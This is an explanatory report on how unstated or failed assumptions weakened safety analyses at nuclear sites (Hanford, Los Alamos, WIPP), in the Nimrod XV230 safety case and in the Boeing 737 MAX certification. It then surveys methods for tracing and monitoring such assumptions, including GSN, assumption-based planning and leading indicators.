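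### Reporting rules for reactors and fuel plants

The NRC rule 10 CFR 50.46 sets a numerical threshold for errors in the models that predict whether a commercial reactor's emergency cooling would work after a pipe break. One of the models' main results is the highest temperature that the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, would reach. The rule also limits that temperature to 2,200°F.

As the rule stood in early 2025, an operator that found an error had to estimate its effect on this temperature. Errors and changes that added up to more than 50°F were significant, and the operator had to report them within 30 days with a schedule for reanalysis or other action. The operator could report smaller ones annually. If the corrected result broke a safety limit, the operator had to propose immediate steps to comply.

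Operators calculate the total by ignoring plus and minus signs. Suppose one correction raises the predicted temperature by 30°F and another lowers it by 25°F. The net change is only 5°F, but the total is 55°F and the operator must report it. This rule is good because two large errors that happen to cancel are evidence of an unreliable model. Criticality engineers could total changes in k-effective the same way. This would not help when an assumption was never in the model, as with the slow build-up of uranium at Columbia.

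Fuel plants have much shorter deadlines. Under the NRC rules that applied in early 2025, a plant had one hour to report that none of the items relied on for safety against a particular accident remained available and reliable. It had 24 hours to report a condition that its analysis had missed or treated wrongly, if that condition caused the plant to fail NRC's safety performance requirements. Both deadlines run from discovery, so a plant that misreads its evidence can report very late, as Columbia did. DOE's process has a lower threshold, because the contractor must notify DOE of a *potential* inadequacy without first showing that the facility fails a requirement.

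In *Proposed NRC Rule Seeks to Accelerate Nuclear Energy Tech Deployment*, Edwards (June 2026) reported that the NRC had proposed changes to its fuel-plant rules to speed up the licensing of new fuels. The agency had also asked for comments on topics including how plants should control changes.

### Periodic review in the United Kingdom

British nuclear operators must also review their safety cases even when nothing seems wrong. Condition 15 of the standard site licence requires "periodic and systematic review and reassessment of safety cases". Operators usually carry out a major review every ten years, comparing the plant with modern standards and considering aging and operating experience.

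A full review every ten years can catch gradual changes, but it could have come too late for the Columbia scrubber, which exceeded its limit within seven years of the new evaluation. Periodic review therefore has to supplement a process for acting on new information.

### The Hanford waste boxes

Workers at Hanford's Central Waste Complex found that a large waste box stored outdoors held more fissile material than its limit allowed. According to DNFSB's *Hanford Activity Report for the Week Ending February 28, 2025* (2025), they then found that the material was more concentrated in some places than the criticality safety evaluation assumed. The evaluation therefore did not apply to the box, and the site had not met a specific administrative control. The contractor decided that the box needed a new evaluation and began writing temporary restrictions and an inspection schedule to maintain double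 contingency.

Two weeks later, the contractor concluded that this was not a potential inadequacy of the safety analysis, because existing controls adequately protected the box. DNFSB's *Hanford Activity Report for the Week Ending March 14, 2025* (2025) records the decision but does not describe the controls.

Both conclusions can be right. The criticality evaluation covers a particular operation, while the documented safety analysis covers the whole facility and may have enough margin to absorb an error in one evaluation. So the number of potential inadequacies a site declares is a poor measure of how many assumptions have failed, since in this case an important assumption failed without adding to the count.

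An earlier box at the same complex, packed in 1974 with a glovebox from a plutonium plant, had the opposite problem. In 2020, a new radiation measurement suggested that it held nearly ten times as much fissile material as the original records showed, more than the worst case in the criticality evaluation. According to *Hanford Activity Report for the Week Ending October 2, 2020* (Bradisse, Caleca and Fox, 2020), the contractor doubted the result, partly because a neighboring container might have affected the reading, but still restricted the area and banned moving the box. After workers moved the neighboring container and measured again, the figure fell to about a third of the first result, which was within the criticality evaluation but still over the facility's inventory limit.

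### The Los Alamos plutonium facility

At Los Alamos, the Board's staff found questionable assumptions in a safety analysis before it took effect. The contractor had sent DOE the new draft analysis in April 2024 for the laboratory's Plutonium Facility, which makes pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. DNFSB (2025) published the staff's review, dated August 11, with a letter to the Secretary of Energy dated October 10.

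The accident of most concern is an earthquake that starts a fire and releases plutonium. Many plutonium facilities rely on fans that draw air through filters. At a similar facility at Livermore, two filter stages let through 0.1% and 0.2% of the particles that reach them, so about 2 in a million escape:

0.001 × 0.002 = 0.000002

Livermore assumes that everything escapes if the ventilation isn't running. Los Alamos does not rely on its fans to protect the public in such an accident. Its analysts count on the building to hold most of the plutonium, and on sprinklers to cool the fire so that less hot air pushes particles out. They calculate that between 1.6% and 6.7% would escape from the first floor, depending on the location. These controls reduce the calculated dose to the public from 257 rem to about 7 rem, compared with DOE's guideline of 25 rem.

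The calculation needs many more assumptions than Livermore's. For example, analysts must assume which doors are open and for how long, which walls are standing, and how much furniture and paper could burn. Even the emergency lights matter, because people who leave in the dark may keep the doors open longer. After discussions with the Board's staff, the facility began installing lights that would survive a strong earthquake, and had installed more than half of them by August 2025.

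The main dispute was about combustible material. Engineers had walked through the rooms, grouped objects that were close together into clusters and calculated which cluster would burn most intensely. The draft had no specific administrative control to stop people from adding to a cluster, and the staff had often seen combustible trash left where it wasn't allowed. The staff wanted a formal limit because the calculated dose to the public depended on the clusters not growing.

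Los Alamos analysts replied that the sprinklers would still work if the largest cluster were three times the expected size, and that the facility's general program for combustibles would prevent such a large excess. This is a strong reply about the size of a single cluster, but it doesn't clearly cover two clusters that catch fire at once or a fire under an obstruction that blocks the spray, both of which the staff also raised.

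The staff also thought the analysts expected too much of the sprinklers. Safety analysts usually assume that sprinklers like these stop a fire from growing, but in the draft the analysts assumed that the sprinklers would shrink it and that almost all the water's cooling capacity would go into the fire. The analysts argued that the sprinklers were designed for rooms with much more to burn.

The 2024 draft contained another assumption, which the Board had already questioned in August 2022, when it was part of the analysis then in force. The assumption was that an earthquake would spill liquid containing dissolved plutonium before the fire heated it. If the liquid boiled in its container instead, about 67 times as much plutonium would become airborne in particles small enough to inhale.

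The true dose would exceed the guideline only if it were more than about 3.6 times the calculated dose. The factor of 67 applies only to the dissolved plutonium, so it does not by itself show that the guideline would be exceeded. The analysts also pointed to cautious assumptions elsewhere, such as treating the plutonium as already airborne when the fire starts. The staff accepted that the overall set of controls was adequate, but wanted better documentation of each assumption before anyone weighed one against another. The Board was more critical in its letter, warning that the analysis depended on assumptions "that cannot be technically verified". The staff's position seems better supported, because they had found weak justifications but had not shown that the public was at risk.

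### A safety board with one member

The Board is less able to press such findings than it was. It should have five members but had only two from January 2025, and Thomas Summers, the acting chair, left on October 18. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) named Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, as the only remaining member and new acting chair. The Board still had one member in August 2026, according to *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a post on the campaigning website nuclear-news.

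Without a quorum, the Board can't issue formal recommendations. Before leaving, Summers authorized senior staff to require reports from DOE (DNFSB, 2025), so some of the Board's work can continue. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the Board's chair complained to Congress in the summer of 2026 that the Board could not get unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous activities or operational databases. The 2020 review depended on sites providing such records.

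### Early restrictions and late discovery

The argument against restricting work over every doubt about a safety analysis is that, at some sites, most doubts do not lead to a declared potential inadequacy. Los Alamos declared one in about a quarter of the cases it investigated, and Y-12 in fewer than a third. Automatic restrictions would have interrupted a lot of work for problems that turned out not to need them, and might also have made people more reluctant to raise doubts.

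Waiting is also risky, because if the doubt about a safety analysis is justified, people work without adequate protection until someone acts. At Los Alamos in 2018, workers could have been without it for 65 days.

However, some restrictions are much more disruptive than others. Telling workers not to move a waste box disrupts very little, so Hanford's contractor was right to do it in 2020, even though it didn't believe the measurement that prompted the restriction. Banning shipments is more disruptive, and closing a plutonium facility is more disruptive still. DOE's guide lets contractors impose temporary controls while they are still investigating. They could do this much more freely, imposing restrictions that disrupt little on the first day and saving the more disruptive ones until they have checked the facts.

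Faster investigation also reduces both the time cases spend under investigation and the time under any temporary restrictions. If Los Alamos had settled each of its 80 cases in seven days, both totals would have fallen by half. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant told the Board's staff that it set its three-day limit to reduce disruption to waste shipments, not to improve safety.

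## Failed assumptions in waste handling and aviation

On May 16, 2014, Los Alamos declared a potential inadequacy of its safety analysis, three months after one of its waste drums burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico. According to *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending May 16, 2014* (Davis, Verhaagen and Plaue, 2014), the laboratory did so because nobody knew the hazards of mixing nitrate salt waste with an organic absorbent. The laboratory's procedure had called for this mixing since August 2012.

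### The waste drum from Los Alamos

The release on February 14, 2014, left 21 people with low-level internal contamination, and monitors detected traces of plutonium and americium offsite, according to the Department of Energy's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP)* (2015).

The drum held nitrate salts left over from purifying plutonium. These salts can contain liquid and can act as oxidizers, which make other materials burn more fiercely. *LANL Assessment of WIPP incident* (Clark and Funk, 2015) explains that WIPP accepts neither oxidizers nor liquids. The plan was therefore to mix the salts with cat litter made of zeolite, a mineral that soaks up liquid and doesn't burn.

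The written control was the step in the procedure that named the absorbent. It relied on the unstated assumption that the absorbent would not react with the salts. This is true of zeolite but not of many organic materials, which in chemistry means carbon-based materials and often includes fuels.

In *Remediation of Selected Transuranic Waste Drums at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2014), DOE Inspector General Friedman traced the wording through the laboratory's documents.

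| Date | Document | Absorbent |
|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | Technical paper by a team of waste specialists | "Kitty Litter/Zeolite clay" |
| July 2012 | Decision to revise the procedure | Kitty litter/zeolite |
| By August 2012 | Handwritten notes given to the procedure writer | An organic absorbent |
| August 2012 | Revised procedure | "an organic absorbent (Kitty Litter/Zeolite)" |
| After September 2012 | Records of the project that certified waste for WIPP | "kitty litter (clay)" |

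The wording in the procedure contradicts itself, because zeolite isn't organic. Workers ended up using a pet litter made from wheat.

The procedure writer told Friedman's staff that nobody had supplied the technical paper or the July decision. An official at Energy Solutions, the subcontractor that repackaged the waste, said the specialists had approved organic litter at a meeting. One of the specialists denied that anyone had used the word "organic".

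### Was it a typing error?

Fox News' *Kitty litter mix-up at fed lab contributed to costly nuclear radiation leak* repeats the popular explanation that the mix-up came from a typo in a manual. Someone may well have written "organic" instead of "inorganic", but if so, the procedure writer probably copied the error from the handwritten notes.

In March 2013 the laboratory added a step for neutralizing acidic liquids without specifying what to use. That September, workers began using a neutralizer with an ingredient that reacts strongly with oxidizers. The product's safety data sheet listed no incompatible materials but included an instruction to check the sheets for any chemicals used with it. The laboratory was required to review the ingredients and didn't. Two incompatible materials got into the same waste by separate routes, which suggests that the review process was at fault and not just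 the typo.

Staff from industrial hygiene, quality assurance, engineering and radiation protection had reviewed the August 2012 revision, and environmental staff had checked it against the permits. The laboratory didn't require a chemist to check whether the materials would react. A laboratory official said the list of reviewers on the signature page was often filled in beforehand with the standard organizations.

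Some people at Los Alamos already knew that mixing organic materials with nitrates could be dangerous. Before the wheat litter, workers had used a carbon-based polymer as an absorbent. According to one of the waste specialists, the laboratory and two DOE offices were told in 2012 to stop using the polymer because of this hazard. But the procedure had never named the polymer, so there was no entry to delete and no obvious place to record the reason for the change. A few months later the laboratory switched to the wheat litter, which was also organic.

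The certification project could also have caught the error, since it received the revised procedure in September 2012. It raised no concerns, and its agreement with the laboratory did not require it to reply.

As of September 2014 there were 713 drums of nitrate salt waste, 508 of them already at WIPP. Some may not have contained the wheat litter, but investigators had traced the release to a single drum. Workers could therefore follow the procedure for a year and a half and see nothing go wrong.

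### Changes after the release

Los Alamos stopped repackaging this waste in May 2014. Friedman recommended that the laboratory have chemists review changes to procedures, give procedure writers the technical papers, and tell writers and reviewers the reason for each change. The last is probably the most useful, because a reviewer who knows that the purpose is to keep organic material away from oxidizers can recognize the word "organic" as a problem without being a chemist.

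DOE also decided to move the laboratory's cleanup work from its nuclear weapons agency to its environmental office. According to a newspaper story reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group, New Mexico fined Los Alamos and WIPP $54 million, and DOE cut the contractor's fee. WIPP did not resume burying waste until January 2017.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in flight. All 14 people on board died. The official inquiry, led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that Haddon-Cave agreed with an earlier military inquiry that a hot-air duct beside a fuel tank had ignited the fuel. New evidence suggested that the fuel had overflowed.

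The Ministry of Defence commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod from the manufacturer, BAE Systems. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the inquiry's report quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. It was meant to determine which hazards needed further action, although a safety case is not itself an administrative control. A former leader of the Nimrod project team said that the analysis had graded an explosion in that compartment "improbable". Army Technology, a trade news site, reports that the officer believed a higher grade would have led to further action.

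Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, a copy of the inquiry's executive summary, describes a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people preparing the safety case therefore treated it as paperwork.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlapped, since the fire hazard involving the hot-air duct, number H73, was in both. The share of hazards with at least one of these labels was therefore at least 40% and less than 70%.

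### What 30 years of flying could show

A good record is some evidence of safety, but weak evidence about rare accidents. If a fleet has a 2% chance each year of losing an aircraft to a particular kind of fire, its chance of going 30 years without such a loss is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

The Nimrod had also changed during those years. Engineers added a second air-conditioning system, with its own hot ducting, in about 1979 and permanent in-flight refueling equipment in about 1989. The early part of the record came from aircraft that lacked one or both of these additions.

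The fleet's history contained better evidence: fuel leaks and duct failures that had not caused an accident. Managers relied on that history, but in The Nimrod Review's *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave criticizes them for not monitoring trends in leaks or analyzing past duct failures.

### Who could have known about the Nimrod

According to the executive summary, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ, a defense technology company, the misleading impression at handover meetings in 2004 that the work was complete. It deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified. In its response, BAE Systems (2009) acknowledged mistakes in its safety review and said it had already applied the lessons.

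The customer also had reason to check more closely. A 1998 review of the Nimrod fleet had warned of low staffing and declining experience, and called for managers who were alert to early threats to safety. The concerns were dismissed in notes of a meeting about the review as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Conditions then got worse as the ministry's logistics organization had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years, full airworthiness audits stopped, and delays to the Nimrod's replacement kept the old aircraft flying longer than planned.

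Haddon-Cave considered these pressures a significant cause of the accident. They help explain why the project team paid too little attention, but a better-staffed team might also have accepted an unfinished hazard list if it was sure the aircraft was safe. The pressures also don't excuse what BAE Systems did at the handover.

### Changes after the Nimrod inquiry

In December 2009, the government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in the *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). It agreed to create an independent military airworthiness authority, make named "duty holders" responsible for safety, and take a new approach to safety cases. The Ministry of Defence had already appointed a chief airworthiness engineer. The earlier reorganizations had eliminated the post of Chief Engineer of the Royal Air Force.

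Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases". In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed "prior assumptions of safety" and "audits of process only" among the faults of the old system. The new name didn't catch on. The Ministry of Defence's guidance still uses "safety case", but it has a section on reviewing and approving assumptions. This would help with a belief like "safe anyway" only if someone wrote it down, and nobody is likely to write down a belief that everyone shares. A duty holder with the authority to ground the fleet has more reason to ask why so many hazards are still open.

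### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push its nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. As first delivered, MCAS could act on a reading from a single sensor. False readings triggered it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

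The written control was an existing checklist for a "runaway" stabilizer, one that keeps moving when it shouldn't. Pilots following it hold the control column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and automatic throttle, turn off electric power to the stabilizer with two cutout switches, and then adjust the stabilizer by hand.

Beneath this were assumptions about pilots that Boeing had taken from guidance by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, lists four:

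- Pilots would readily recognize an uncommanded input and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way.
- Doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to reduce the force needed on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency steps they had memorized.

Because Boeing was confident that pilots could handle unintended MCAS operation in normal flight, it classified this failure as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the design requirements were. The lower rating allowed Boeing to build less protection into the equipment, which left the aircraft more dependent on the pilots.

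### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning and felt the control column get heavier as the nose dropped.

The simulator test did not include the false sensor reading that caused the problem. That false reading also makes the captain's control column shake to warn of an impending stall, and sets off alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differ. The pilots on the real flights therefore had several problems to diagnose at once, instead of the one that pilots faced in the simulator.

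MCAS also became more powerful during development. In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend it to lower speeds, and the most it could move the stabilizer in one activation rose from about 0.6 to about 2.5 degrees. Boeing reassessed the hazard by having pilots evaluate the change in a simulator, and it kept the rating of "major". The assessment still did not include the other alarms.

The FAA was poorly placed to notice. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel the FAA commissioned to examine the certification, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the documents sent to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function", Reuters reported. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reported that Boeing had not briefed regulators adequately on the system. The FAA had also assigned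 too few specialists to the new design, Insurance Journal (2019) reported.

Some of the people checking the Boeing Max's design were Boeing employees to whom the FAA had delegated its authority. A review panel found signs of "undue pressures" on them, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA Boeing Max Certification Report* (2019).

### What the pilots did

Three crews faced false MCAS activations on the flights the NTSB examined. The first crew flew the Lion Air aircraft on its last flight before the crash. After countering several nose-down movements, the captain cut the power with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return, and turned the power off again. The crew completed the flight using manual trim.

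The next crew used the electric trim switches on the control column to counter more than 20 movements in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. On the Ethiopian flight, the crew used the cutout switches while the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling back hard to stay level. Flight data suggest that they later restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

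These accounts show a problem with the third assumption. The Lion Air pilots acted to reduce the force on the controls, as the guidance predicted. But if the false reading persisted, using the trim switches reset MCAS, and it moved the stabilizer again five seconds later. Boeing had expected pilots to recognize continuous movement as a runaway stabilizer, but MCAS moved the stabilizer for up to about ten seconds, stopped, and started again after the pilot had corrected it.

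The "major" rating depended on pilots responding promptly every time, and none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The first crew landed safely, which shows that the procedure could work but doesn't justify the rating. One could argue that the pilots who crashed failed to follow a sound procedure, but the NTSB did not judge them, as its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed in an agency announcement.

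The FAA's response to the first crash also relied on pilots. On November 7, 2018, it ordered changes to the flight manual that described the effects of a false reading and told crews to leave the switches in the cutout position. The software was still unchanged when the second crash occurred four months later.

### Earlier warnings about pilots and alarms

FAA researchers warned in 1996 that the number of alerts after a major failure could make it hard for pilots to identify what had failed. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make mistakes with a particular design, and called for better ways to check assumptions about how pilots would respond. The investigation of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, found that a series of failure messages had not helped the crew diagnose the problem quickly. Boeing and the FAA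 could have learned from these findings before the FAA certified the MAX in 2017.

### Changes to the aircraft and the rules

The FAA (2021) lists the use of a single sensor and repeated MCAS commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft's return to service. Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors, activate only once per event, and never push the nose down harder than pilots can counter with the control column. Pilots also had to train on the system in a simulator. These changes reduce the number of things pilots must do right, so they are much stronger than the 2018 manual revision.

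The NTSB made seven recommendations in September 2019. For the MAX and all other US airliners, it wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they assume that pilots will respond correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for testing such assumptions and to write those methods into its rules.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. This should make it harder for manufacturers to give a system more control over the aircraft during development without the regulator's knowledge.

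In August 2024 the FAA revised 14 CFR 25.1309, its main rule on system safety, to state that no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition. This rule might not have prohibited the original MCAS, which one faulty sensor could set off. Boeing had rated the hazard "major", a level below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would intervene. A manufacturer that made the same assumption under the new rule could reach the same rating, and the ban would not apply.

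A rule already required alerts to be easy to understand even when several occur together, but there was no requirement to test the assumption about pilots with all the alerts present. The NTSB's request for test methods is therefore more important than a stricter limit on single failures.

### Which assumptions were unstated

| Case | Assumption | Where someone had recorded it | What could have exposed it |
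|---|---|---|---|
| Waste drum | The absorbent will not react with the salts | Nowhere in the procedure; the technical paper named a safe material | A chemist's review of the ingredients |
| Nimrod | An aircraft that has flown for 30 years is safe | Apparently nowhere in the safety case | A study of past leaks and duct failures |
| 737 MAX | Pilots will recognize the fault and respond at once | FAA guidance and Boeing's assessment | A simulator test with a false sensor reading and all its alarms |

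Of these cases, the Nimrod safety case is the clearest example of an unstated assumption. It was supposed to establish whether the aircraft was safe, but the people preparing it had already decided that it was.

At Los Alamos, the specialists specified the right material, but the people who wrote and reviewed the procedure didn't know why it had been chosen. The assumption behind the choice was left out when the specialists' requirements were turned into a procedure.

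For the 737 MAX, the main assumptions were explicit. FAA guidance stated that pilots would act immediately, and Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models. In the format criticality engineers use, an analyst might have entered "FAA guidance" as the justification and "none required" as the confirmation method. The official source may have made the assumption less likely to be properly tested, because each manufacturer could cite the guidance without having to defend the assumption. Another assumption, which was unstated, was that pilots would respond the same way whether or not other alarms were going off.

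Writing the assumptions down did help after the crashes, because the NTSB could compare them with what the three crews had done. Six months after the second crash, it asked the FAA to check other airliners for the same weakness. The Nimrod inquiry, by contrast, had to work out what people had believed when they signed off the safety case years earlier.

Before an accident, each of these assumptions is one of hundreds, and investigators rarely write about the ones that turn out to be true, so the tests look easier in hindsight than they would have at the time. One way to choose which assumptions to test is to rate each hazard again as if the assumption were false. Without the prompt pilot response, the rating for unintended MCAS operation would have risen from "major" to "catastrophic", which is a good reason to run the simulator test with the alarms on.

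## General methods for tracing and monitoring assumptions

To re-rate a hazard as if an assumption were false, an engineer has to know which conclusions depend on that assumption. These dependencies can be hard to find in a long written safety case. Drawing on published work and discussions with Rolls-Royce safety engineers, Kelly and McDermid reported in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* that many safety cases left assumptions implicit, so anyone assessing a change had to do "a significant amount of detective work".

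### Two notations for safety arguments

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing a safety argument as a diagram. Researchers at the University of York started developing it in the early 1990s. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by a British group called the Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines six main symbols:

- **Goal:** a claim, such as "the glovebox stays subcritical".
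- **Strategy:** the reasoning that connects a claim to smaller claims.
- **Solution:** a reference to evidence, such as a calculation or test report.
- **Context:** information that limits or explains a claim, such as the operating limits it covers.
- **Assumption:** an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement" that must be true for the claim to hold.
- **Justification:** the author's reason for wording a claim or choosing an approach.

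An assumption applies to the claim it is attached to and the whole argument beneath that claim, so the author only has to write it once. A justification applies only to the item it is attached to. Authors may not draw loops, because a claim must not support itself, even indirectly. This rule won't catch every circular check, since two calculations that use the same faulty data library form no loop and look like two separate pieces of evidence.

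The other common notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), produces a similar tree. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) uses a version of CAE that treats assumptions more strictly. In its software example, the test process is sound if the testers have a sound way of judging results, follow a sound procedure and test the software that will actually be used, provided that nothing else could spoil the tests. The paper makes that last condition a "side claim", which needs its own evidence.

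In GSN, an author could write the same condition as an assumption and offer no evidence. One example in the GSN standard is an argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated every hazard. Its stated assumption is "All credible hazards have been identified", which is probably the hardest part to establish. The diagram follows the rules of the notation, but SCSC warns that using GSN does not make an argument true.

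### Following a change through an argument

Kelly and McDermid show how to trace a change with part of the argument for a reactor trip system, the equipment that shuts a reactor down in an emergency. The main claim is that the system responds in less than 5 seconds. Three smaller claims support it:

- Analysis of the software gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds.
- The slowest response in testing was 2.4 seconds.
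- The system detects any part of the program that runs for too long.

The first claim depends on results from a timing analysis tool. It also has two assumptions attached: that the analysts used correct times for each processor instruction, and that they used correct times for reading inputs and sending outputs.

Suppose someone finds a flaw in the tool. The engineer puts a cross on the timing results and follows the arrows upward to the 2.7-second claim and then to the 5-second claim. The 5-second claim is now weaker, but the tests still support it. The engineer then reruns the analysis with a corrected tool. If the result is 2.9 seconds, the engineer only needs to update the 2.7-second claim, because 2.9 is still below 5. Kelly and McDermid compare this kind of margin to a car's crumple zone.

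A false assumption affects more of the argument, because everything beneath the claim inherits it. To adapt the example, suppose the plant installs a slower processor, so the instruction times are wrong. The engineer crosses out the assumption, the 2.7-second claim, and the smaller claims and timing results under it, then works upward as before. Rerunning the tool with the old instruction times would produce 2.7 seconds again and appear to confirm the claim. With the correct times, the 5-second claim would still hold if the response took up to about 85% longer (5 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 1.85).

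The engineers ran the tests on the old processor, so the 2.4-second figure is out of date too, even though no arrow connects the tests to the assumption about instruction times. The diagram omits an assumption the tests needed, that the plant uses the hardware the engineers tested. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that a goal structure records only some of the dependencies in a safety case, and that engineers have to work out the others before they use it. The example also shows a limit to their advice to support important claims with diverse evidence, because one new processor undermines both the analysis and the tests, although they seem diverse.

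Their rules identify everything a change might affect, and an engineer then decides which effects are real. They suggest that the engineer write down the reason for any "no impact" decision. To repair the argument, the engineer can find new evidence, narrow the context or weaken the requirement. Any of these repairs may damage another part of the argument, so the engineer has to trace their effects too.

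Few companies seem to have automated this work. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a systematic review of the published methods, found that industry still did it by hand, with errors and at high cost. The methods also flagged more items than a change affected. Too many false alarms could lead engineers to dismiss real effects, just as trivial rules on a plant floor distract from important ones. *ACCESS* (2024) cites a finding that some practitioners assess changes without a record of how the parts of a safety case are connected.

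### Changes that nobody proposes

Tracing a change starts when somebody recognizes that there is one. Chemical plants have a formal process for this, called management of change. In the United States, the workplace safety regulation 29 CFR 1910.119 requires it at plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals. The employer must have written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, operating procedures and facilities. Before making a change, the plant has to consider:

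- its technical basis;
- its effect on safety and health;
- any revisions to operating procedures;
- how long it will last;
- who must authorize it.

The plant must also inform and train the affected workers before they start up the changed process.

The regulation does not require a review for a "replacement in kind", meaning a replacement that meets the design specification. This exemption is sensible, since otherwise every new gasket would need a review, but it relies on the specification including everything that matters. For example, if a vessel's specification omits its width, a wider vessel counts as a replacement in kind.

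The change process misses slow drift because nobody proposes it. At the Columbia fuel plant, a working change process should have caught the decision to take the filters out of the ovens, but not the buildup of uranium in the scrubber, which nobody had decided on. The regulation requires plants to update their hazard analyses at least every five years, which gives them a chance to notice drift, but a lot of drift can accumulate between updates.

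Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, distinguishes planned changes, for which engineers can prepare a response, from unplanned ones, which they can find only by checking whether their assumptions still hold. Her example is the 2002 midair collision over Überlingen, Germany. The cockpit collision-avoidance system, TCAS, can tell pilots to climb or descend. Its designers assumed that two controllers would be on duty, that pilots would obey TCAS if a controller contradicted it, and that airlines would train them to do so.

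The control center had been breaking the first assumption at night for some time. The airline had also long not been training its pilots as assumed, and apparently nobody was checking whether it did. It is unknown whether pilots had disobeyed TCAS before, because nobody had checked. An engineer who reviewed every proposed change to TCAS would not have found any of this.

### Assumption-based planning

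RAND, an American research organization, developed a method for checking assumptions in the late 1980s and early 1990s to help the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, explain that planners had been extrapolating current trends into one likely future, which worked badly once the Cold War ended. The new method starts from an existing plan and has five steps:

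1. List the important assumptions, including unwritten ones.
2. Decide which of them could fail within the planning period.
3. Choose "signposts", events or thresholds that would show an assumption weakening.
4. Choose "shaping actions", which help to keep the assumption true.
5. Choose "hedging actions", which prepare for its failure.

If the assumption is that oven filters keep uranium dust out of a scrubber, a signpost might be dust in the duct behind a filter. Changing the filters regularly would be a shaping action. Keeping a trained crew and enough safe containers ready for an unplanned clean-out would be a hedging action.

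Planners can't do this for everything. In his later book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar advises them to concentrate on assumptions that are both "load-bearing", meaning that the plan depends on them, and vulnerable. A typical exercise finds one or two of these that the planners had not stated. In late 2000, for example, a manufacturer's plans appeared to assume that the economy would keep booming. Its head of planning was surprised when Dewar's team pointed this out, and the market declined before the company had finished considering a downturn.

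Dewar also explains how organizations stop noticing their assumptions. When a plan succeeds, the organization turns it into standard procedures and forgets what made it work. Eventually everyone accepts the assumptions and nobody can challenge them, as happened with the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". One remedy is to show an outsider a list labeled as all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. People like to add to such a list, and Dewar reports that their additions include some of the most critical omissions.

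### Leading indicators

Leveson adapted RAND's method to engineering. In this approach, a leading indicator is a warning sign that a safety assumption has failed or is weakening. Many companies track general indicators instead, such as maintenance backlogs. Before it lost the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, NASA was collecting 600 metrics a month, and according to Leveson none of them helped predict the accident.

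Leveson derives indicators from the hazard analysis. Engineers list what the system must never do, work out how each of these things could happen, design controls to prevent them, and record the assumptions behind each control. For example, TCAS must not distract pilots at critical moments, so its designers let pilots switch off its climb and descend instructions. The designers assumed pilots would do this only during takeoff or on final approach to parallel runways. Pilots who do it at other times lose the protection, so somebody should check when pilots use the switch.

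Each indicator needs a person responsible for it and four entries: the assumption, how to check it, when to check it, and what to do if it is false. The example below applies this to a scrubber like the one at Columbia.

| Assumption | Check | Warning sign | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little uranium collects in the inlet | Every six weeks, weigh and analyze what workers remove | More than 3.3 kg of uranium, the rate at which a yearly clean-out stops being enough | Clean every six weeks and reopen the evaluation |
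| Uranium dissolves in the spray water | At each cleaning, test any solids for uranium | Uranium in the solids | Stop relying on liquid samples |
| The oven filters stay in place | Inspect them monthly | A missing or torn filter | Shut the oven down and inspect the duct |

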